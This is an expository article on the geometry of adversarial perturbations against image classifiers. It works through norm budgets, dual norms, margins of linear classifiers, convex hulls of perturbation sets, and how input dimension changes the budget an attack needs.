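# The geometry of adversarial perturbations: norm constraints, dual norms and when attacks exist

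## Perturbations, norms and what counts as a successful attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to a classifier's input so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal they show. Researchers have studied these perturbations mostly on images, where a person comparing the original with the altered copy often sees no difference.

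The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and his colleagues then changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, in whichever direction increased the network's error. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though to a human eye it was still the same panda. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judged neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

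The panda example shows that a successful attack can exist, but it doesn't give a general rule for when one does. That depends on the classifier, the input x, and the perturbation set, which contains every change the attacker may make to x. With a change, or perturbation, δ, the classifier receives x + δ instead of x. A successful attack exists if at least one δ in the perturbation set makes the classifier's answer wrong.

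### Linear classifiers

Linear classifiers are the simplest case, and the one where the question has an exact answer. To a classifier, an input is a list of d numbers, and d is the input dimension. The small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. A linear classifier has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the products:

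$$w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

This sum is the score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Many linear classifiers also add a constant to the score, which shifts the boundary between the classes but doesn't change the argument. Some, such as logistic regression, turn the score into a probability, but the sign of the score still decides the class.

The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. The boundary is a line when the input has two numbers, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane (a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions) when it has d. The weight vector w is perpendicular to the boundary.

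Adding a perturbation to the input adds a separate term to the score:

$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta$$

The second term does not depend on x. To change the predicted class, the attacker needs a δ for which w·δ has the opposite sign to w·x and is larger in absolute value. A score of exactly zero needs a tie-breaking rule, but this matters only at the exact budget where attacks begin to exist. Whether an attack exists therefore depends on how large w·δ can get within the perturbation set. When a norm limits the perturbation, this maximum is the budget times the dual norm of w.

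A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 1) gives the input x = (1, 1) a score of 4. The perturbation (−1.1, −1.1) lowers the score by 4.4 and flips the class. The perturbation (−1.4, 0) also flips the class, lowering the score by 4.2 while changing only the first number. Which perturbation is smaller depends on how we measure size. If size means the largest change to any one number, the first is smaller, at 1.1 against 1.4. If size means the total of all changes, the second is smaller, at 1.4 against 2.2. An attacker with a limit of 1.2 on the largest change can therefore use only the first of these perturbations, while one with a limit of 1.5 on the total can use only the second.

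Although GoogLeNet is not a linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of the panda example with linear models because these also have adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

### Three norms and their shapes

A norm is a rule that gives a size to a list of numbers. The size is zero only when every number is zero, doubling the list doubles its size, and the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. Three norms do most of the work in this field:

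$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

All three are ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of δ is the p-th root of the sum of |δi|^p. As p grows, the largest |δi| dominates the sum, and the limit is the ℓ∞ norm.

The budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, and the ℓp norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose ℓp norm is at most ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc of radius ε, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc fits inside the square. Their boundaries meet only on the axes, where a perturbation changes a single number. The square reaches twice as far as the diamond along the diagonals, and this gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls widens as the dimension grows.

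The size of a change to an image depends on which of the three norms is used. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, changing one colour value by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in all three norms. Changing fifty colour values by 0.01 each gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in ℓ1, about 0.07 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ∞. Changing the remaining three thousand values by the same amount would not increase the ℓ∞ size.

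An ℓ1 budget leaves room for a few large changes, since spreading the same total change over more pixels does not reduce the norm. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, describe ℓ1 attacks as very sparse, leaving most of the image unchanged. An ℓ2 budget limits the sum of squared changes, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out can stay small even when many pixels change a little. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to each value but not the number of values that change. Goodfellow and colleagues chose ℓ∞ because a camera or file format already discards differences below its precision, so a classifier should not react to them, however many there are.

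Some papers also use the "ℓ0 norm", which counts the entries a perturbation changes. It is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged instead of doubling it.

Budgets in different norms are not comparable as bare numbers. Croce and Hein use 12 for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 and give 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ as the standard values. Take the last one. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, or about 0.031, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

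$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

which is about three and a half times the usual ℓ2 budget. The same conversion works for the other two budgets, remembering that no colour value can change by more than 1:

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Largest change to one value | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Largest possible ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, ε = 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
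| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |

None of these three sets contains another. The ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by sixteen times as much as the ℓ∞ attacker, and the ℓ∞ attacker can make a total change eight times the ℓ1 budget. A classifier that withstands every attack in one set may still be fooled by an attack from either of the others.

Every colour value in a perturbed image must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the ball that meets this restriction. Croce and Hein found that the restriction matters most for ℓ1, where the budget is large enough to push a single value far outside the range. The theory of linear classifiers usually leaves it out and uses the whole ball.

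### Robust error

So far the question concerns one input. Over a whole population of inputs, the usual measure is the robust error, the share of inputs for which some permitted perturbation makes the prediction wrong. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, define it as

$$E_{\mathrm{rob}}(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\}\Big]$$

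Here y is the correct label of x, ŷ(x + δ) is the classifier's prediction after the attack, and **1** equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one δ in the ball produces a wrong answer. The expectation averages over inputs and their labels.

At ε = 0, the robust error equals the ordinary error rate. Increasing ε only adds permitted perturbations, so the robust error never falls. The robust error also includes inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack, because "no change" is a permitted perturbation. Many papers report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error.

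The two rates can differ greatly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. Neural networks with ordinary training do no better. Salvatore and colleagues report one with 94.78% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy.

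### Whether an attack exists and whether anyone finds it

The maximum in the formula is over every perturbation in the ball, which is too many to try one by one. For a linear classifier, one can write down the worst δ directly, and the 99% above comes from that perturbation. For a neural network, one normally runs a search algorithm and measures the fraction of inputs on which it succeeds. Each success proves that an attack exists, but the search may miss attacks on other inputs, so this fraction is a lower bound on the robust error.

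Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much a good search misses, using networks small enough to check exactly. Their networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so one can write the whole network as linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit that might switch within the ball. Given enough time, a solver then either finds a misclassified input inside the ball or proves that there is none.

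On one MNIST network with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a strong search by projected gradient descent (repeated small steps that raise the network's loss, each followed by a return to the ball) found attacks for 39.22% of the test images. Attacks actually existed for 48.98%, so the search missed them for almost one in ten of the test images. At a budget of 0.1, on a network with the same architecture, the search found attacks for 4.11% of the images, and attacks existed for 4.38%. The search was most likely to miss an attack when the smallest successful perturbation was barely within the budget.

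Many verification methods err in the opposite direction. They save time by replacing the set of outputs that the network can reach with a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the input is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the wrong answer may lie in the part that the simplification added. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) concludes that such methods underestimate how robust a network is. For the MNIST network at budget 0.4, the best earlier method of this kind could only show that the robust error was at most 62.49%. Search and certificate together would have shown only that the robust error was between 39% and 62%.

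Exact answers cannot always be computed in a reasonable time. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image, Tjeng and colleagues could place the robust error of one 500-unit network only between 14.36% and 30.81%, although on another with more than 100,000 units they ran out of time on just 0.31% of the images. Most published figures for larger networks still come from search, and such figures have overstated robustness in the past. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes two defences that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones. Croce and Hein found that earlier ℓ1 attacks handled the limits on colour values only approximately, so they never reached parts of the permitted set and made networks appear more robust than they were.

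### Changes of equal size that differ in kind

Even an exact robust error assumes that no perturbation in the ball changes the input's true class. The three norms depend on the sizes of the individual changes but not on their positions. Shuffling the entries of δ across the image therefore leaves all three norms the same, though it can turn a recognisable shape into speckle.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a goldfinch. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise with the same norm leaves a grainy goldfinch. That norm is much larger than the budgets in the table, but changing what a simpler image shows takes a much smaller perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels,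 which is within the ℓ0 budgets that papers commonly report.

The formula for robust error does not account for this, because y remains the label of the original input. If an attacker paints in the pineapple and the classifier answers "pineapple", the formula counts that as a mistake. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore distinguish consistent attacks, which change the model's prediction but not the score that determines the true label. Their example is the panda. An alteration that turned the panda into another animal would be inconsistent, and the classifier should change its answer in response.

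## How the dual norm measures what an attacker can do to a linear classifier

The most that an attacker can change a linear classifier's score is the budget ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓp* norm, where

$$\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^*}=1$$

The ℓ2 norm is therefore its own dual. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other (taking 1/∞ as 0), so the power of an ℓ∞ attacker depends on the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and the power of an ℓ1 attacker depends on the ℓ∞ norm of the weights.

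### The largest change in the score

Each number in the input contributes wiδi to the change in the score. These contributions add up to the most when they all have the same sign, so

$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\sum_i|w_i||\delta_i|$$

An ℓ∞ attacker can't make any |δi| larger than ε, so the sum on the right is at most ε(|w1| + … + |wd|), which is ε‖w‖1. An ℓ1 attacker has a total of ε to spend, and each unit of it moves the score by at most the largest |wi|, so the sum is at most ε‖w‖∞. Hölder's inequality covers these two cases and everything between them:

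$$|w\cdot\delta|\le\|w\|_{p^*}\,\|\delta\|_p$$

For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the proof uses Young's inequality. For any two non-negative numbers a and b, the product ab is at most a^p/p + b^p*/p*, with equality exactly when a^p = b^p*. Rescale δ and w so that ‖δ‖p = 1 and ‖w‖p* = 1, which shrinks or stretches both sides of Hölder's inequality by the same factor. Then apply Young's inequality to each product |δi||wi| and add up the results:

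$$\sum_i|\delta_i||w_i|\le\frac{1}{p}\sum_i|\delta_i|^p+\frac{1}{p^*}\sum_i|w_i|^{p^*}=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p^*}=1$$

So far this is only an upper limit. To reach it, the attacker needs equality in every coordinate, which makes |δi| proportional to |wi| raised to the power p* − 1. With the right signs and the full budget, the perturbation is

$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\frac{|w_i|^{p^*-1}}{\|w\|_{p^*}^{p^*-1}}$$

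where sgn(wi) is +1, −1 or 0, according to the sign of wi. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) gives this vector, without the factor ε, as the case of equality. Its ℓp norm is ε, and multiplying it by w gives exactly ε‖w‖p*. Reversing all its signs lowers the score by the same amount. The limit is therefore the true maximum:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_{p^*}$$

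For norms outside the ℓp family, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) and *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) define the dual norm as the largest value of w·δ over the unit ball. The equation then holds by definition, but the dual norm still has to be computed. For ℓp norms, Hölder's inequality gives its value.

### The margin and the best perturbation

An attack exists exactly when the largest possible change is at least as large as the score:

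$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_{p^*}\ge|w\cdot x|$$

Dividing by the dual norm gives the margin, the smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero:

$$\text{margin}_p(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_{p^*}}$$

If the classifier adds a constant b to its score, w·x + b replaces w·x. Vilucchio and colleagues state the same existence condition for what they call an inconsistent attack, but the condition covers every perturbation in the ball, including those that do not change the true label.

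A perturbation exactly as large as the margin only reaches the boundary, so in practice the attacker makes it slightly larger. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) builds an attack on neural networks from this formula and lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derive the margin by finding the smallest δ that brings the score to zero. At this minimum, there must be a number λ for which λw has dual norm 1 and λw·δ = ‖δ‖p. The first condition gives |λ| = 1/‖w‖p*. Since w·δ must equal −w·x to cancel the score, ‖δ‖p = |w·x| / ‖w‖p*.

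*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the margin as the radius of the smallest ball around x that meets the decision boundary. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube and normally touches the boundary at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the full amount. The ℓ2 ball is round and touches at the foot of the perpendicular from x, so the perturbation runs along w. The ℓ1 ball also normally touches at a corner, but its corners lie on the axes through x, so only one coordinate has moved.

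Take w = (3, −4, 12) and an input with a score of 6.5. The attacker has to lower the score by 6.5:

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Smallest successful budget | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 + 12 = 19 | 6.5/19 ≈ 0.342 | (−0.342, 0.342, −0.342) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13 | 6.5/13 = 0.5 | (−0.115, 0.154, −0.462) |
| ℓ1 | 12 | 6.5/12 ≈ 0.542 | (0, 0, −0.542) |

The ℓ∞ perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights. The ℓ2 perturbation is a multiple of w, and the ℓ1 perturbation can spend its whole budget on the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. If several weights tie for largest, the ℓ1 attacker can split the budget among their features but doesn't need to. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) likewise describes a change to a single feature as the extreme case of an ℓ1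 attack.

Other values of p fall in between. For p = 3, the dual exponent is 1.5, each |δi| is proportional to the square root of |wi|, and the smallest budget is about 0.451. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) credits this general formula for the nearest point on a hyperplane to Melachrinoudis (1997).

The ℓ∞ attack needs the smallest ε because, for equal ε, the ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls. Its perturbation is still larger when measured in the ℓ1 norm, at about 1.03, which is nearly twice the ℓ1 norm of the ℓ1 attack's perturbation.

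How a linear classifier spreads its weights determines which norm it is weak against. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies artificial data with one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each a noisy number whose mean is a small positive multiple of the label. A classifier that reads only the strong feature has a single weight of 1, so every dual norm of its weights is 1 and its typical margin is 1 in every norm. A classifier that adds up 100 weak features, each with a mean of 0.2 times the label, has a typical score of 20. The ℓ1 norm of its weights is 100 and their ℓ∞ norm is 1. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives a typical margin of 0.2 against an ℓ∞ attacker and 20 against an ℓ1 attacker, and the gap widens as the number of features grows.

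Tramèr and Boneh also prove that no classifier can avoid this on their data. The ℓ∞ attacker has enough budget to reverse every weak feature's correlation with the label, and the ℓ1 attacker has enough to reverse the strong feature's. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier, linear or not, is then wrong at least half the time.

### Perturbation sets that are not norm balls

Nothing in the existence condition requires a ball. For any perturbation set S, the support function is the largest value of w·δ that the set allows:

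$$h_S(w)=\max_{\delta\in S}\,w\cdot\delta$$

For an ℓp ball of radius ε, this is ε‖w‖p*. If S is symmetric, meaning that it contains −δ whenever it contains δ, an attack exists exactly when hS(w) ≥ |w·x|. (S has to include its own boundary, or the attacker might get arbitrarily close to the maximum without reaching it.)

An ellipsoid suits inputs whose entries have different precision, such as readings from a good sensor and a bad one. Suppose the attacker must keep the sum of (δi/ai)² at or below ε², where a larger ai leaves more room in coordinate i. Writing ui = δi/ai turns the ellipsoid into an ordinary ℓ2 ball and the weights into aiwi, so

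$$h_S(w)=\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2w_i^2}$$

For an ellipsoid tilted relative to the axes, δᵀA⁻¹δ ≤ ε² with a positive definite matrix A, the same substitution gives ε√(wᵀAw). In the running example with a = (2, 0.5, 0.25), the rescaled weights are (6, −2, 3) and their ℓ2 norm is 7, so the smallest successful budget is 6.5/7, or about 0.929. The best perturbation is roughly (−1.59, 0.13, −0.10). Most of the change now goes to the first coordinate, which has the smallest weight in magnitude but is allowed to change by far the most.

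Another attacker may change at most m coordinates, each by at most ε. The attacker does best by changing the m coordinates with the largest |wi| by the full ε, so the support function is ε times the sum of the m largest |wi|. With m = 1 this is the ℓ1 attacker's ε‖w‖∞, and with m = d it is the ℓ∞ attacker's ε‖w‖1. For w = (3, −4, 12) and m = 2, the sum is 16 and the smallest budget is about 0.406. Without the cap on each change, changing one coordinate with a nonzero weight would be enough to flip any input, so the number of changed coordinates, which the "ℓ0 norm" counts, would not measure how robust the classifier is.

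For some natural attackers, the set of allowed perturbations is not symmetric. Someone who can shine a light on an object can brighten pixels but not darken them, so each δi lies between 0 and ε. To raise the score, this attacker brightens the inputs with positive weights, for a gain of 15ε in the example. To lower it, the attacker can only brighten the input with weight −4, for a drop of 4ε. Bringing a score of −6.5 up to zero therefore takes a budget of 0.433, while bringing a score of +6.5 down to zero takes 1.625. In general, the most the attacker can move the score toward zero is hS(w) when the score is negative and hS(−w) when it is positive. Tramèr and Boneh also treat the largest and smallest values of w·δ separately in their proofs.

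### Convex hulls and unions of norm balls

The one-coordinate attacker has a much smaller set of perturbations than the ℓ1 attacker. In two dimensions, its set is a cross, while the ℓ1 attacker's is a filled diamond. But the two sets have the same support function, because the diamond is the convex hull of the cross, which is the set of all weighted averages of the cross's points.

Against a linear classifier, a perturbation set is always exactly as strong as its convex hull. The proof is one line. A point in the hull is an average δ = λ1δ1 + … + λnδn of points in S, with non-negative weights λj that sum to 1, so

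$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(w\cdot\delta_j)\le\max_j\,w\cdot\delta_j\le h_S(w)$$

Averaging perturbations in S doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier, because the average changes the classifier's score by no more than the best of those perturbations does. But any perturbation outside the closed convex hull of S helps against some linear classifier. A hyperplane separates that perturbation from S, and the classifier with this hyperplane as its boundary withstands everything in S but not the extra perturbation. So for linear classifiers only the hull matters, and no smaller convex set could replace it.

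The attacker therefore only needs the set's extreme points, or corners, which are the points that are not averages of other points in the set. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* (2021) uses this fact for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls. An ℓ1 ball in d dimensions has only 2d corners.

Now give the attacker a choice between two norm balls, say ℓ1 with budget ε1 and ℓ∞ with budget ε∞. The support function of the union is the larger of the two:

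$$h(w)=\max\big(\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty,\ \varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big)$$

With ε1 = 0.5 and ε∞ = 0.3 in the running example, the two terms are 6 and 5.7. Both are below 6.5, so the classifier is safe from both attacks. It is also safe from an attacker who combines 40% of one perturbation with 60% of the other, since mixtures stay inside the convex hull of the two balls. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for any pair of ℓp balls, a linear classifier that is safe from both attacks is also safe from their mixtures.

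They also show that mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image can make an attack stronger than either type alone, even against a linear classifier. In their model, a rotation moves the one strong feature to any of N positions, and an attacker who uses half the rotation budget can choose from N/2 of them. Halving the noise budget halves the damage from noise, but half the positions can do nearly as much damage as all N. An attacker who uses half of each budget can therefore keep most of the damage from rotation and add half the damage from noise. This is possible because the combined perturbations lie outside the convex hull of the two separate sets of perturbations.

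Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p≥1*, use the hull to get guarantees for norms that nobody tested. If a linear classifier withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it withstands every ℓ2 ball that fits inside their hull. An ℓ2 ball of radius r fits if r‖w‖2 ≤ h(w) for every w, so the largest radius is the minimum of h(w)/‖w‖2. Rescaling w doesn't change this ratio, so let the largest weight be 1. Then h(w) is at least ε1, and it stays at ε1 as long as the sizes of the weights sum to at most R = ε1/ε∞. Under that limit, ‖w‖2 is largest when as many weights as possible equal 1 and one more takes the leftover fraction α. Letting the sum exceed R gives no smaller ratio. The radius is therefore

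$$r=\frac{\varepsilon_1}{\sqrt{R-\alpha+\alpha^2}}$$

which agrees with the formula that Croce and Hein prove for all p.

On CIFAR-10 with the usual budgets of 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, R is 382.5, α is 0.5 and r is about 0.614. A linear classifier that withstands the standard ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks must therefore also withstand the standard ℓ2 attack, whose budget of 0.5 is smaller than r. For a classifier with an arbitrary boundary, safety on the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls guarantees safety only up to an ℓ2 norm of about 0.218. This is the norm of the smallest perturbation outside both balls, which has one coordinate at ε∞ and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the other 3,071.

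### Pixel values between 0 and 1

If every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, the permitted set is the part of the ball that satisfies −xi ≤ δi ≤ 1 − xi. This set is still convex, but it is no longer symmetric, and it depends on the input.

For an input with a positive score, each coordinate has a certain amount of room in the harmful direction. The room ri is xi if the weight is positive and 1 − xi if it is negative. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε or by its room, whichever is smaller, so the largest drop in the score is

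$$\sum_i|w_i|\min(\varepsilon,r_i)$$

With an ℓ1 budget, the attacker changes the coordinate with the largest weight as far as the pixel range allows, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. With an ℓ2 budget, the perturbation is still a multiple of w, except that any coordinate that would go past 0 or 1 stops there, and the multiple grows to compensate. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that each of the three problems can be solved exactly in time proportional to d log d, about the time it takes to sort the pixels.

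The input x = (0.5, 0.25, 0.5) has a score of 1.5 − 1 + 6 = 6.5 under the example weights. The attacker has room to lower the first value by 0.5, raise the second by 0.75 and lower the third by 0.5. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations from the table fit within these limits, so those margins stay the same. The ℓ1 perturbation doesn't fit, because it would lower the third value by 0.542. Lowering that value by 0.5 takes 6 off the score, and the attacker can remove the remaining 0.5 by raising the second value by 0.125. The smallest ℓ1 budget therefore rises from 0.542 to 0.625. This is in line with the finding in *Mind the Box* that the limits on pixel values matter most for ℓ1.

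A search that ignores the limits and cuts off the excess afterwards, as Hein and Andriushchenko say earlier attacks did, would miss this attack. At a budget of 0.625, the unrestricted ℓ1 attack puts all of its change into the third value. Cutting off the excess leaves the score only 6 lower, so the classifier would wrongly appear safe at this budget.

The limits can also rule out attacks altogether. If the classifier adds a constant of 5 to its score, the lowest score of any valid image is 5 − 4 = 1, so no budget can make the score negative. The formula that ignores the limits would still give a finite margin.

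### Several classes

A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class, fj(x) = wj·x + bj, and predicts the class with the highest score. Call that class c. To make class j overtake it, the attacker has to close the gap fc(x) − fj(x), and the perturbation changes this gap by (wc − wj)·δ. Each rival therefore gives a two-class problem in which wc − wj plays the part of w, and the attacker chooses the easiest:

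$$\text{margin}_p(x)=\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\|w_c-w_j\|_{p^*}}$$

Hein and Andriushchenko derive this for linear classifiers, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use it to choose each step of DeepFool. The inputs that the classifier assigns to class c form a region with flat faces, one for each rival class that borders it, and the margin is an input's distance to the nearest face. The region is convex, so the convex-hull argument applies unchanged.

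The easiest rival class to reach may not be the one with the second-highest score, and it can depend on the norm. Suppose one rival trails the predicted class by 6.5 with a weight difference of (3, −4, 12), and another trails by 7 with a weight difference of (8, 8, 8). The distances to the first, from the table, are 0.342 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.542 in ℓ1. The distances to the second are 7/24 ≈ 0.292 in ℓ∞, 7/13.86 ≈ 0.505 in ℓ2 and 7/8 = 0.875 in ℓ1. The second rival is therefore closer in ℓ∞ despite its lower score, while the first is closer in ℓ2 and ℓ1.

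### Curved boundaries

These results require w to be the same everywhere. When the boundary curves, replacing w with the gradient of the score at x gives only an estimate of the margin, which can be badly wrong even in one dimension. For example, the score 1 − x² is zero at x = 1 and x = −1. At x = 0.1 the score is 0.99 and the slope is −0.2, so the formula gives a margin of 4.95, but the true distance to the boundary is 0.9.

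DeepFool handles this by taking the step given by the formula, recomputing the gradient at the new point, and repeating until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that this produces very small perturbations in practice, but they don't claim that the method always finds the smallest one.

The convex-hull result can fail too, since the inputs that receive one class need not form a convex region. In an example on their artificial data, Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker choose between ℓ∞ noise and an ℓ1 perturbation. They build a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature, so a huge change to that feature does no more harm than a moderate one. Its error is at most 35% against either choice. They then let the attacker combine the two, using two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one third of the ℓ1 budget. This is enough to set the strong feature to zero and cancel every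 weak feature's correlation with the label. The input then carries no information about the label, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time.

Real networks may be closer to the linear case than this construction suggests. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models* proposes the hull as a rule of thumb for piecewise-linear networks. Tramèr and Boneh tested mixed ℓp attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found the networks about as robust to them as to an attacker who could choose any one of the unmixed attacks.

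## How the number of input dimensions changes the budget an attack needs

Researchers have long suspected that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack, a suspicion Godfrey and colleagues trace back to the discovery of adversarial examples. Two mathematical arguments support it. The first is that the dual norm of the classifier's weights often grows faster than the score as dimensions are added. The second is that in many high-dimensional data distributions, almost every point lies close to an error, whatever the classifier. Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they rely on assumptions that photographs often don't meet.

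### Dual norms can outgrow the score

Suppose the d weights of a linear classifier are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average absolute value of a draw is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so ‖w‖1 is about 0.80d. The average square is 1, so ‖w‖2 is about √d. The largest absolute value grows far more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln d).

Now let the entries of the input also be independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The score adds up d products, about half of them negative, and because most of the total cancels, the score has a typical size of only √d. An ℓ∞ attacker can change it by ε‖w‖1, so the budget needed is

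$$\varepsilon\approx\frac{\sqrt d}{0.80\,d}\approx\frac{1.25}{\sqrt d}$$

The table gives the budgets for CIFAR-10 images and for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on the photo collection ImageNet.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Budget needed | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.80d | 1.25/√d | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| ℓ2 | √d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
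| ℓ1 | √(2 ln d) | √d/√(2 ln d) | about 14 | about 80 |

Only the ℓ∞ budget falls in absolute terms, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets also fall relative to the size of the input. A typical input has an ℓ2 norm of √d, which is 55 for the smaller images and 388 for the larger ones, so an ℓ2 perturbation of size 1 falls from 1.8% of the input's norm to 0.26%. The ℓ1 budget rises about sixfold, while the input's ℓ1 norm rises 49-fold.

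Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to predict that vulnerability grows in proportion to d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected this to √d. Engineers usually start a network with weights of size about 1/√d, so that its outputs don't grow with the number of inputs, and this removes one factor of √d from the attacker's effect. The normally distributed weights above are larger, but this doesn't change the budget, because rescaling w multiplies the score and the dual norm by the same factor.

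### Random noise of the same size

Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each entry of the input goes up or down by ε. The resulting changes to the score mostly cancel, and their sum typically has size ε‖w‖2, or about ε√d. An attacker who chooses the signs changes the score by 0.80εd. This is 0.80√d times the typical random change, or about 44 times for d = 3,072 and 310 times for d = 150,528.

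At d = 3,072 and ε = 0.023, the attacker can change the predicted class of every input whose score is below √d in absolute value. If scores are normally distributed, that is about 68% of inputs. Random noise with the same ε moves the score by about 1.25, compared with a typical score of 55, and changes the class of about 0.7% of inputs. ε would have to be around 1, as large as the variation in the data, before noise could change the class of a typical input.

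A classifier can easily pass a noise test and still fail under attack, because in high dimensions nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the weight vector w. A random perturbation of length r therefore moves the input only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* gives the same factor for linear classifiers with random weights, where the noise needed to change the label is about √d times the distance to the boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extended the comparison between random and worst-case noise to nonlinear classifiers.

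### When more dimensions do no harm

The 1.25/√d rule applies when every feature has a nonzero weight. If only s of the weights are nonzero, the ℓ∞ budget is about 1.25/√s, however many other features the input has. With s = 100, it is 0.125. This sparsity also makes the classifier more vulnerable to an ℓ1 attacker, who needs a budget of roughly 3 instead of the 14 needed when all d = 3,072 weights are nonzero.

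The rule also depends on most contributions to the score cancelling. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial data, the contributions of the weak features mostly don't cancel. Adding more of these features increases the typical score and ‖w‖1 in proportion, so the typical ℓ∞ margin doesn't change.

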